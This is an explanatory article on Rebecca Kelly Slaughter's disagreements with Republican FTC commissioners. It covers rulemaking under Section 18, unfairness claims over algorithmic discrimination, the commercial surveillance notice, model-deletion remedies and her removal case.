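# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's disagreements with Republican FTC commissioners over technology and AI

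## The FTC's powers, the commissioners and Slaughter's programme

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democrat, served as a commissioner from May 2018 until President Trump removed her in March 2025. She publicly disagreed with her Republican colleagues about how the agency should deal with companies that depend on personal data and, later, with companies that sell AI. Those colleagues were at first Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, then Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Congress had passed no general privacy or AI law, so most of the arguments were about how much the agency could do under a few broad words in an old statute.

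### How the commission works

The FTC has five seats. The president nominates commissioners for seven-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. The president also picks one of them as chair. The chair directs the staff and largely controls what comes up for a vote, but has only one vote. The commission needs a majority to sue a company, settle with it, start a rulemaking or order a study, so a 2–2 split blocks action. When seats are empty, the remaining members keep all the commission's powers, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025).

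Commissioners who want to explain a vote publish a concurring or dissenting statement, or sometimes one that concurs in part and dissents in part. These statements are not binding, but many FTC cases against technology firms settle without a judge's opinion, and a dissent may then be the only official record of the opposing argument.

Slaughter dissented in September 2019, when the Republican majority settled with Google over YouTube's collection of children's data. Under the settlement, people who upload videos must label the ones aimed at children, and YouTube turns off behavioural advertising on those. Slaughter objected that the settlement did not require YouTube to check the labels, although both YouTube and the uploader earn more from a children's video that carries no label. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), by Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, quotes the objection that the order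 "looks like a fence but one with only three sides". Votes did not always follow party. In December 2020 Wilson, a Republican, joined Slaughter and another Democrat, Rohit Chopra, in a statement supporting a study of nine social media and video companies.

Section 5 of the FTC Act carries most of the agency's consumer protection work. It bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and also unfair methods of competition, which is the antitrust side. The FTC (2025) gives the two consumer tests in an overview of its legal authority. Deception is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. That definition comes from a policy statement of the commission's own. The unfairness test is in the statute, and the FTC must show all three parts of it:

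- the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers";
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

If a gym advertises "cancel any time" and then refuses to let members cancel, that is deception. If it promised nothing but keeps charging the cards of people who have left, it has not lied to anyone. The practice is still unfair, because former members lose money through charges they could not have seen coming, and nobody gains anything that would justify them. Since unfairness, unlike deception, does not require anything misleading in what a company says, leaves out or does, it covers more conduct and leaves commissioners more room to disagree about injury and benefit.

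The agency has several ways to act on these tests. A consent order is a binding settlement in which the company accepts the terms without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. Each later violation can bring a civil penalty. The FTC can also use the slow procedure of Section 18 to write a rule that defines particular practices as unfair or deceptive for every business it covers. A company that knowingly breaks a rule owes penalties, while a first violation of Section 5 alone generally carries none. In a 6(b) study, the FTC compels companies to answer questions in writing, whether or not it suspects them of anything, and it can publish much of what it learns.

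### The commissioners and their majorities

| Commissioner | Party | On the commission | As chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Kelly Slaughter | Democrat | May 2, 2018 to March 18, 2025 | Acting, January 21 to June 15, 2021 |
| Noah Phillips | Republican | May 2, 2018 to October 14, 2022 | |
| Christine Wilson | Republican | September 26, 2018 to March 31, 2023 | |
| Melissa Holyoak | Republican | March 25, 2024 to November 17, 2025 | |
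| Andrew Ferguson | Republican | From April 2, 2024 | From January 20, 2025 |

Republicans held three of the five seats when Slaughter arrived, under chairman Joseph Simons, and kept them until Simons left in January 2021. President Biden had by then made Slaughter acting chair. Reuters reported in *U.S. FTC names Rebecca Slaughter acting chair of the agency* (2021) that she would work with two Republicans, Phillips and Wilson. Chopra stayed on for some months, so the commission was split 2–2, and Slaughter could pass nothing without a Republican vote during her five months as acting chair.

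That changed in June 2021, when Lina Khan became chair and gave the Democrats a third seat. They held the majority until January 2025, except for another 2–2 split between Chopra's departure in October 2021 and Alvaro Bedoya's arrival in May 2022. After Wilson resigned, the commission had no Republicans for about a year, until Holyoak and Ferguson, Virginia's former solicitor general, filled the two empty seats in spring 2024. Khan's departure at the end of January 2025 left two commissioners on each side, with Ferguson as chair. Republicans have held the majority since March 18.

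On that day Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which also concerned a dismissed FTC commissioner. Trump alleged none of these grounds, and told the two that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and courts twice returned her to office for a few days. A district judge reinstated her on July 17, 2025, but an appeals court paused that order on July 21. The appeals court then reinstated her on September 2, until Chief Justice Roberts intervened on September 8. Two weeks later the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) kept her out while the case continued. On June 29, 2026 the Court upheld her removal by six votes to three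 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Presidents can now fill such agencies with their own side, as ABC News reported in *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026). The ruling did not strike down the three-per-party cap, but a president can defeat its purpose by leaving the other seats empty.

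### What Slaughter wanted the agency to do

Slaughter's programme for algorithms goes back to *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a speech she gave at the UCLA School of Law on January 24, 2020, as a member of the minority. In August 2021, by which time the Democrats had a majority, she published a long article with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal that kept the speech's title and many of its examples.

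In the speech, Slaughter criticized what she called the "Because AI" argument. People were naming a technology as if that settled the legal question, whether to shield a practice from scrutiny or to condemn it outright. She argued that most failures of algorithms have older human counterparts, so the FTC's experience with those applies. She worried that software can spread a bias widely while hiding it behind a result that looks like neutral arithmetic.

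She sorted the harms by their effect on the person. Someone may lose a benefit such as a job or a loan, never see the opportunity because the advertisement went to other people, or get a worse price because a system singled them out. She listed the causes as bad training data, conclusions that the data cannot support, a failure to test, and proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking fact about a person stands in for race or sex. In 2021, Slaughter and colleagues added the broader problems of business models built on capturing attention and algorithms that help companies collude or shut out rivals.

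Her examples came from four fields. In employment, Amazon had trained a hiring tool on past résumés, mostly from men, and the tool learned to mark women down. Amazon dropped it before using it. Another company claimed it could read more than sixty personality traits from a 30-second video. In a third case, researchers placed three job advertisements on Facebook and requested the same audience for each, but Facebook showed the lumber job to an audience that was 90 percent male, the supermarket cashier job to one that was 85 percent female, and the taxi job to one that was 75 percent Black.

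Slaughter acknowledged that the evidence on algorithmic lending was mixed. A study of mortgages found that face-to-face lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on home purchases and 3.6 more on refinancing. Algorithmic lenders discriminated less, with gaps of 5.3 and 2.0 basis points, but the researchers could not establish why the gaps remained.

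Slaughter's best-documented example came from health care. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose chronically ill patients for extra help, and it estimated how sick they were from how much their care had cost. White patients spend more than equally sick Black patients, for reasons unrelated to need, so the algorithm ranked white patients higher. Researchers compared its scores with the actual illnesses of about 46,000 patients at one hospital and estimated that the flaw cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra help by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers and reduced the bias by 84 percent.

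On housing, she relied mainly on a charge by the Department of Housing and Urban Development that Facebook's "Lookalike Audiences" tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, sorted people by likes, location and purchases in a way that tracked race and other protected traits. Her examples therefore carry quite different weight: an abandoned prototype, a government charge, and a study with outcome data. They are good evidence that such failures happen but much weaker evidence of how common they are, which is one reason she also wanted the FTC to use its 6(b) power to study algorithms.

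She proposed to start on the rest with existing laws. The ban on deception was easy to apply, because a vendor that says its software can predict good employees needs evidence for the claim, like any other advertiser. Slaughter described unsupported claims of this kind as "new technology, same old lack of substantiation". Her plan for the ban on unfair practices was more ambitious. She thought it could be used against a company that secretly collects sensitive data to feed an algorithm, and also against one whose algorithm denies people an opportunity because of their race or sex.

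Much of the programme depends on this last step, because the FTC has no general civil rights statute to enforce. Slaughter conceded that the agency's explicit powers over discrimination were "fairly limited" and that unfairness was "an imperfect tool", since the FTC would still have to prove that consumers could not avoid the harm and that no benefit outweighed it. In the case of the health care algorithm, patients lost care and could hardly have avoided a ranking they knew nothing about. But the software also directed help to many people who needed it, which a defendant would cite as a benefit. The FTC's best reply would be that if the manufacturer could remove most of the bias and keep the product, the benefits never depended on the flaw.

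Slaughter could draw on narrower laws for credit and housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, but its regulation generally stops lenders from recording a borrower's race or sex for anything except mortgages, which makes bias in car loans or credit cards hard to detect. An exception allows lenders to collect the data to test themselves. Very few do, perhaps for fear of producing evidence against themselves, and many of those who want to check have to guess a borrower's race from surname and address. Slaughter wanted the FTC to encourage self-testing and treat it as a sign of good faith. She would see a lender that did not test as showing "indifference to alarming credit disparities".

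The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires accuracy from companies that sell reports on people, including those that screen tenants by computer. One such screening company paid $3 million in 2018 to settle FTC charges. The Act also entitles a rejected applicant to a notice and a chance to correct errors. Slaughter and her colleagues saw a weakness in this, because each applicant learns only of their own rejection and cannot tell from it whether a whole group is being turned away. The 2021 article also promoted a newer remedy, algorithmic disgorgement, which makes a company delete the models it built with wrongly obtained data.

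Slaughter did not think existing law was enough. She backed a bill in Congress that would make companies assess the effects of their automated decisions. She was also prepared to consider bans on particular uses of AI, though she warned that they could prevent useful innovation. But a bill might never pass, and enforcement comes after somebody has been hurt. Of the FTC's existing powers, only Section 18 rulemaking could set general duties for companies in advance. She called that route "slow and imperfect" in January 2020 but urged her colleagues to take it.

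## Whether the FTC should write rules for data and algorithms

Slaughter urged her colleagues to make rules under Section 18, which is slower than ordinary rulemaking. Most federal agencies make a rule by publishing a proposal, taking written comments and publishing a final text. The FTC can do the same when Congress tells it to regulate a particular subject, such as car dealers, according to the American Action Forum's *The FTC and Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking*. For rules on unfair or deceptive practices in general, it must follow the longer procedure of the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which Congress tightened in 1980.

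### From advance notice to penalties

1. The FTC publishes an advance notice, which describes a problem and asks the public about it. The agency's oversight committees in Congress receive a copy beforehand.
2. If the commission decides to go on, it publishes a proposed rule with actual text. For a rule with large economic effects it must add a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.
3. Interested people can ask for an informal hearing. If they dispute a fact that the commission has to settle, they may get to cross-examine witnesses and present evidence of their own.
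4. The commission votes on a final rule and publishes a statement of its basis and purpose.
5. Opponents can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which can set it aside if the evidence does not support it, or if limits on cross-examination kept out facts needed for a fair decision.

Before the FTC can propose the text of a rule, it must also have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". It can point to orders it has already issued against the practice, or to other information that indicates a widespread pattern, but outrageous conduct by one company is not enough.

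The whole procedure can take a little over two years. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists the dates for a rule on hidden fees. The commission published an advance notice in November 2022 and a proposal a year later, held a hearing with seventeen participants in April 2024, and issued the final rule in January 2025. By then it had narrowed the rule from fees for goods and services in general to fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

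One benefit of a rule is that the FTC can seek penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone does not allow. In 2021, these penalties were up to $43,792 a day for a knowing breach. The FTC can also sue rule-breakers for refunds.

Refunds became much more important in April 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for about forty years courts had also ordered refunds under it. The FTC had used the section to return billions of dollars to consumers, but the justices held unanimously that it does not authorize refunds. If a company has broken no rule, the agency must now usually win a case before its own administrative judges, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard is hard to apply to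 data practices, because a company can collect far too much about people while sincerely believing that the law allows it. With a rule in place, the FTC can skip the administrative case and does not have to prove dishonesty.

Slaughter was acting chair at the time of the *AMG* decision. She had set up a rulemaking group in the general counsel's office a month earlier, so the decision strengthened her existing case for rulemaking. She and her Democratic colleagues did not think that rules could replace what the agency had lost, and they still wanted Congress to repair Section 13(b).

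### The 2021 change of procedure

On July 1, 2021, two weeks after Khan became chair, the commission voted 3–2 to rewrite its internal procedures for Section 18. Slaughter wrote a statement for the majority, which Khan and Chopra joined. Phillips and Wilson voted no.

| | Before July 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the officer presiding over the hearing | The chief administrative law judge | The chair, who can also take the role of chief presiding officer |
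| Who settles the list of disputed facts | The presiding officer, after ample public comment | The commission, starting with the proposed rule |
| Who chooses speakers and cross-examiners | The presiding officer | The commission |
| Staff report on the evidence | Staff published it for comment | No longer required |

Slaughter said the change ended "decades of self-imposed red-tape". She expected it to produce timely rules on subjects such as data abuses and dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make). In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Adoption of Revised Section 18 Rulemaking* (2021), the majority argued that Congress had laid down a manageable procedure, and that the deregulators who ran the agency in the 1980s had added steps until people believed Section 18 was unusable. Removing those steps left every statutory requirement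 in place. The public would still have more chances to take part than in ordinary rulemaking, and the agency would now publish communications that commissioners and their advisers received about a pending rule.

Wilson and Phillips (2021), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips*, replied that the majority was speeding up rulemaking "at the expense of public input, objectivity, and a full evidentiary record". They saw the steps that Slaughter called red tape as a remedy for real abuse in the 1970s. In their account, the FTC had used its new power to start rulemakings across the economy, including an attempt to ban all advertising on television programmes for children under eight. Businesses complained that the agency's management controlled the presiding officers. Congress responded in 1980 by adding procedures and protecting those officers'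 independence, and the FTC then wrote further safeguards into its own rules.

The Republican commissioners worried most about who would control the facts, because a chair who wanted a rule could now choose who ran the hearing, and a majority that wanted it could leave an awkward question off the list of disputed facts. They also thought dropping the staff report would save little time, since staff must write a recommendation to the commissioners anyway. They pointed out that the majority had made all these changes without asking for public comment. At the meeting, Wilson warned against disregarding a unanimous Supreme Court that had just admonished the agency over its powers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Chopra Khan Slaughter Take Control of the Federal Trade Commission*.

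Slaughter was right that the statute did not require the discarded steps, but they may still have been useful. The commissioners always made the final decision on a rule, but the old procedure gave opponents a record that someone other than the rule's sponsors had assembled, and courts judge a rule on its record.

The later "Click to Cancel" rule on subscriptions, which Slaughter supported, offers some evidence about the dissenters' fears. The FTC published no preliminary analysis because it estimated that the rule's economic effect would be below $100 million a year. The presiding officer, an administrative law judge, found that the effect would be larger. The commission went ahead without doing the analysis, and an appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025. Wilson and Phillips had predicted that haste would lose cases, and it lost this one. But Congress requires the analysis the FTC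 skipped, and the 2021 changes had not altered that requirement. The presiding officer had also been independent enough to contradict the agency. The Republican-led commission has since started again with a new advance notice, according to JD Supra's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

### The commercial surveillance notice

In December 2021 the FTC announced that it was considering a rule on lax security, intrusive surveillance and algorithmic decisions. Wilson nicknamed the agency's wider rulemaking agenda the "Rule-A-Palooza". On August 11, 2022, the commission voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, with Slaughter, Khan and Bedoya in favour and Phillips and Wilson against. The notice defined commercial surveillance as the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people.

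The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) asked the public 95 questions and proposed no rule text. Some of the questions covered concerns Slaughter had raised in her 2020 speech. The agency asked how common algorithmic errors are, how to measure them, and whether companies should have to certify that their automated decisions meet standards of accuracy and reliability. It asked how common algorithmic discrimination is and whether to restrict systems that produce it, regardless of the data they use. It also asked whether its authority over unfair practices covered discrimination, and whether it should write rules for fields such as housing and employment, where Congress had already legislated.

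Slaughter's main argument was that "case-by-case enforcement has not systemically deterred unlawful behavior in this market," as she said at the press conference, quoted in Nextgov's *FTC Contemplates Rules to Protect Against Commercial Surveillance and Lax Data Privacy* (2022). By then the FTC had brought hundreds of privacy and data security cases over two decades. If the only penalty for a first offence is a promise to stop, a company can reasonably wait to comply until the agency catches it.

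Wilson did not defend the state of the market, and in February 2021 she had been open to a privacy rule herself. The blogger Dissent (2021) relayed her remarks in *FTC Commissioner Wilson Signals Openness to Data Privacy Rulemaking*: "If Congress doesn't act, maybe we do spend that time." By August 2022 Congress did seem to be acting. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill, had cleared a House committee 53 to 2 three weeks earlier. Wilson wrote that the bill's momentum played a significant part in her "no" vote and that she was "gravely concerned" its opponents would use the notice as an excuse to derail it.

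Slaughter said at the same press conference that she also wanted the bill to pass, but that the agency should not wait any longer to build a public record that could support rules. Both commissioners preferred legislation, but they disagreed about how the notice would affect the bill's chances. The bill never reached a vote on the House floor and died when that Congress ended in January 2023. Its failure does not show that the FTC's notice did the damage Wilson feared, since critics publicly objected on other grounds. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and California officials did not want the bill to override the state's privacy law, and Senator Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

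Her other reasons did not depend on there being a bill in Congress. The Free State Foundation's *FTC Initiates Privacy Rulemaking Despite Congressional Momentum* (2022) quotes her complaint that the 2021 procedures reduced public input and gave the chair too much authority over the proceedings. She added that Khan's public statements gave her no confidence that the eventual rule would stay within the agency's jurisdiction. On procedure, Slaughter repeated her reply from a year earlier that all the steps Congress required were still in place.

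Wilson also argued that the notice went well beyond practices that the FTC had evidence were widespread. The agency's own press release partly supported her, since it acknowledged that "very little is known" about the automated systems companies use. Slaughter answered that the purpose of the notice was to gather evidence. "The FTC can't take action based on vibes," she told an advertising industry audience, as AdExchanger's *Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Clears The Air About The FTC's 'Scary' Rulemaking Process* reported. She thought the record would be valuable even if no rule came of it. This is a good defence of an advance notice, because the prevalence test applies only when the FTC proposes a rule. To propose one on algorithms, the FTC would have needed far better evidence of how often they fail than Slaughter's own examples provided.

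Finally, Wilson expected the courts to reject rules that exceeded the FTC's authority. Six weeks before the vote, the Supreme Court had decided *West Virginia v. EPA*, which threw out a federal plan for power plants under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Rules on personal data could affect almost every business in the country. Slaughter answered that the size of an industry does not limit the FTC's authority over it.

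Slaughter had a point, because Section 18 of the FTC Act expressly authorizes rules against unfair or deceptive practices and has no exception for big markets. But judges applying the major questions doctrine also ask whether an agency is claiming a surprising new power under an old statute. A ban on secretly selling people's location would resemble cases the FTC already brings, but a requirement that companies certify the accuracy of their algorithms would look much more like a new regulatory system and be easier to challenge in court.

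Phillips pressed this last point hardest. He accused the majority of trying to put rules by "unelected commissioners" on a par with statutes, and the Free State Foundation quotes his objection that the FTC was considering regulating "common business practices we have never before even asserted are illegal". His examples were personalized advertising and reliance on consumers' consent. He also complained that the notice's 95 open-ended questions gave businesses no idea what rule might follow, and that limits on the use of data could raise prices, since many free services rely on data for revenue.

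Slaughter replied that an FTC rule cannot make lawful conduct unlawful. She repeated this at a technology conference in January 2024 and said that rules make clear to companies what the agency considers a violation, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *CES 2024* (2024). She is right about the law, but her reply leaves most of Phillips's complaint unanswered. If the FTC has never challenged a practice, nobody has established that it was already illegal, and the rule would be the first official finding that it was. Much then depends on how broadly commissioners interpret the word "unfair".

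Phillips wrote that the notice would "recast the agency as a civil rights enforcer", policing algorithms for disparate impact "without a statutory command". A neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact when it harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Slaughter believed that the law already contained such a command, because its ban on unfair practices could cover this kind of harm.

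The two sides were closer on data security. Phillips called it "one area ripe for FTC rulemaking" and complained that the notice gave it too little attention. The agency had years of orders against companies with careless security, which count as evidence under the prevalence test. A narrower notice might have won his vote, though he left the commission two months later.

### What became of the rule

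The FTC had received more than 10,000 comments by the end of November 2022. The rulemaking was still at an early stage in January 2024, and the Democrats had not proposed a text when they lost their majority a year later. Slaughter had been right that waiting for Congress could mean waiting indefinitely, but her own side did not finish the second step in nearly two and a half years. The slow procedure cannot fully explain this, since the fees rule started three months after this one and was completed, though it dealt with a much smaller subject.

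The FTC's agenda of September 2025 still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 omits it, although the agency appears not to have formally withdrawn it. In January 2026 its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). Ferguson's commission still uses Section 18 for other rules. It has restarted the subscription rule and issued an advance notice on fees for online delivery and groceries. Ferguson described the notice to senators in the hearing covered by *FTC Oversight Hearing*.

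The FTC never issued the surveillance rule, so no court ruled on it. The nearest comparison is the agency's ban on most non-compete clauses, which a Texas court blocked in August 2024. The FTC had based that ban on its separate power over unfair methods of competition, not on Section 18, so the ruling supports Wilson's warning about the courts' attitude more than her doubts about the surveillance rule. The commission voted 3–1 on September 5, 2025, to abandon its appeals in the non-compete litigation. Slaughter, back in office for a few days by court order, voted against.

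The Supreme Court touched on the FTC's rulemaking in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, though its holding covers only the president's power to remove commissioners. In listing reasons why the FTC exercises executive power, Chief Justice Roberts mentioned that it makes binding rules that give content to the "startlingly abstract" idea of unfair or deceptive practices. Justice Gorsuch went further in a solo concurrence, writing that agencies often make law with "hardly any statutory guidance" and using the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices as his first example.

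Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial regulation, notes that these remarks were not necessary to the decision but reads them as a possible sign of future challenges. Congress can cure a major questions problem by writing more clearly, but that alone would not resolve Gorsuch's concern. The nondelegation doctrine, which he has long wanted to revive, bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without meaningful limits. The Court has not struck down a statute on that ground since 1935. The law professor Jeff Sovern, whom the blog cites, points out that Congress did set limits on unfairness in the statute's three-part test.

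Roberts's opinion supports Gorsuch's view less than their shared language suggests. The Supreme Court majority described the power to fill in the details of broad statutes as "executive through and through", whereas Gorsuch regards much of it as legislative power that Congress has given away. If the power is executive, an agency can exercise it without taking over Congress's role, and a future commission could still try to write Slaughter's rule. In practice, the commission would need the president's consent, because the president can now remove commissioners at will and, since February 2025, an executive order has required the FTC to send significant rules to the White House budget office for review before issuing them.

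## How far unfairness reaches and what remedies should cost companies

### Discrimination as an unfair practice

In August 2022, Phillips accused the majority of recasting the agency as a civil rights enforcer, continuing an argument that had begun over the commission's March settlement with Napleton, a car dealership group. The commission had accused Napleton of slipping unwanted fees onto bills and charging Black customers more for credit. Khan and Slaughter wanted to add a count of unfair discrimination under Section 5. Phillips and Wilson opposed it, and the four-member commission deadlocked, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (2026).

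In a joint statement on March 31, Khan and Slaughter argued that discrimination can meet all three parts of the unfairness test. Customers lose money, and they cannot avoid the loss because they cannot change their race or influence how the company treats them. Charging one group more also brings no benefit to consumers or competition that outweighs the injury. They applied this argument to disparate impact as well as to disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait.

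Slaughter was already thinking about algorithms. Civil rights statutes cover particular fields, such as housing, employment and credit. Slaughter and colleagues noted that Congress had not designed any of these statutes for automated decisions that use large amounts of data correlated with race or sex. Discrimination is hard to prove in court, and harder when nobody outside the company can see how a system reached its result. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to prove injury but not motive, and it could bring cases in almost any industry.

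The theory first appeared in a complaint in October 2022, after Bedoya's arrival gave the Democrats a majority. Passport Automotive, another dealership group, added two percentage points to the interest rate on loans it arranged for customers. Employees could reduce the markup for someone who had a competing offer or a limit on monthly payments. Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, summarized the allegations that Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers over three years, and Latino customers $235 more.

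The same reasoning would apply to software. Suppose a lender's model sets the interest on car loans using ZIP codes but not race, and Black borrowers end up paying $250 more over the life of a loan than white borrowers who are just as likely to repay. If this happens to 20,000 Black borrowers, the injury comes to $5 million, which is clearly substantial. A borrower would struggle to avoid it because she sees only her own offer and cannot know that others got a better one. The lender would reply that she could have shopped around. That defence has some force in a case like Passport, where a competing offer could remove the markup, but only for customers who knew that the rate was negotiable.

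Weighing the benefits is harder, because the answer depends on what counts as the practice. If the practice is the whole model, the lender can point to faster decisions and cheaper loans for most customers, which may well be worth more than $5 million. If it is only the $250 gap, the lender has almost no benefits to cite. Phillips complained that the Passport majority had defined the practice in the second way, treating the disparity as both the injury and the conduct, so that no benefit could outweigh it.

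In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) propose a middle way that counts only the benefits the lender could not get without the disputed practice. The lender would then have to show that no other model could do nearly as well with a smaller gap.

### The Republican objections

Phillips supported most of the Passport complaint, including the counts on deceptive fees and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act count, which covered the same interest markups as the unfairness count. He called the unfairness count "entirely gratuitous" because it brought customers no extra money and added nothing to the order. He thought the majority had included it only to announce a new power. Wilson also dissented from that count.

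Phillips's main legal argument was that when Congress bans discrimination, it says so explicitly. It names the groups it protects and the fields the ban covers, and it decides whether an unintended disparity is enough to break the law. Section 5 does none of this. Phillips thought the majority's theory could therefore cover a price difference based on customer loyalty, a dating service that lets people filter by religion, or a music service whose algorithm recommends more men than women. Chopra had called unfairness a "gap-filler" for civil rights law in 2020. Phillips answered that Congress had left those gaps on purpose.

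Section 5 does not mention discrimination, but that does not settle the question by itself. It does not mention data security either, and Phillips cited data security cases as a proper use of unfairness. His point about gaps is stronger, because Congress has legislated on discrimination many times and chosen different limits each time. If the commission used unfairness to punish a disparity in a field Congress had left out, it would be overriding one of those choices.

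He also predicted that the FTC would end up condemning practices that civil rights law permits. In a typical disparate-impact case, a company can defend a neutral policy by showing a legitimate business need, and it then loses only if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. The unfairness test has no such defence and instead requires weighing harms against benefits, which can produce a different result.

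Gillis and colleagues tested how differently disparate impact and unfairness would apply to lenders. They trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public datasets of incomes in the 1994 US census, German credit records and Boston mortgage applications. They then treated one model in each set as the lender's and looked for alternatives that the law might require the lender to adopt. For disparate impact, they assumed that an alternative could be at most about two points less accurate. For unfairness, they allowed any loss of accuracy if the gap between groups shrank enough, and they varied the required reduction from one to four points for each point of accuracy lost.

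On the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but were 4.5 percent less accurate. A lender might have to adopt one of these models under unfairness law but not under disparate-impact law, roughly as Phillips feared. But on the mortgage data, an alternative passed the disparate-impact test and failed every version of the unfairness test, so neither body of law was always stricter. These results depend on exchange rates that the researchers chose, because no court or agency has set any. The models predicted outcomes such as approval and credit risk, so the findings apply only loosely to a dispute about prices.

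Courts might have settled some of these questions but never had the chance to. The commission brought two more complaints with unfair-discrimination counts while it had only Democratic members, then a fourth in August 2024 against Coulter, an Arizona dealership group. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, accused Coulter of charging Latino customers more than similar white ones. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, replied that it was "no coincidence" that the theory had appeared only in consent orders, which kept it from judicial review. Ferguson also dissented from the unfair-discrimination count but accepted the credit discrimination count "with some reservation".

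They got better evidence the next day, when the commission filed nearly identical allegations against Asbury, a dealership group that had refused to settle, but left out the unfairness count. Ferguson concluded that the majority "does not want a court to look under the hood". The majority may have omitted the count to keep a strong case simple, since the credit statute already covered Asbury's conduct, but the statute also covered the conduct in Coulter, where the majority had included the count.

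Holyoak could also point to a 2023 ruling by a federal court in Texas, which rejected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's attempt to police discrimination under its ban on unfair practices. Congress had copied that ban almost word for word from the FTC's. The court found that the ban did not mention discrimination, protected groups or disparate impact, and that Congress had separately told the bureau to enforce the credit discrimination law. Both points also apply to the FTC. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya warned that Holyoak's reading would give lawbreakers "effective immunity" under Section 5. Holyoak answered that they were assuming the liability they had to prove.

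The legal argument reflected a deeper disagreement about whether companies should pay attention to race at all. Holyoak feared that managers who could be personally liable for a statistical disparity would protect themselves by bringing race into everyday decisions. Slaughter wanted lenders to monitor their results by race because decades of officially race-blind lending had not removed racial gaps. Holyoak's worry applies less to this monitoring than to how a lender responds to a gap, if the easiest way to close it is to set different terms by race.

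The Republican view is now official policy. On August 7, 2026 (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026), the commission voted 2–0 to renounce disparate-impact claims under every statute it enforces and discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders. The FTC also agreed to relax some of the obligations it had imposed on Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter.

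The FTC relied partly on the Texas ruling, although in the same document it dismisses district court decisions in favour of disparate impact in lending because they bind only the parties. It also relied on an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. The policy does not bind future commissioners, but for now the FTC will not act against a lending model that overcharges a protected group unless it can find intent. Free Press objects in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most algorithms discriminate without being designed to. State consumer protection laws may still apply, and Gillis and colleagues expect them to matter more as federal agencies withdraw.

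### Deleting the model as well as the data

Slaughter won Republican votes much more easily for algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first ordered it in 2019, under a Republican majority, against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Slaughter helped make it a regular remedy.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is the clearest example. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, although it was on by default for most of them. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to train recognition software, which it sold to businesses. A trained model keeps working after its training data is deleted, so the January 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, as well as the photos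 of people who had closed their accounts and the facial data it had extracted without consent. All five commissioners voted for the settlement.

In March 2022 the commission applied the remedy to children's data. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected their personal information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent, as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The vote was 4–0, with Phillips and Wilson in favour.

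Slaughter reasoned that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally or from an algorithm it built with that data. A company that loses only the data may still profit from breaking the law. She wanted other companies tempted to train AI on such data to conclude it was "not worth it". For legal authority, Slaughter and colleagues relied on the commission's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation, and on an older Supreme Court decision that lets the FTC "close all roads to the prohibited goal".

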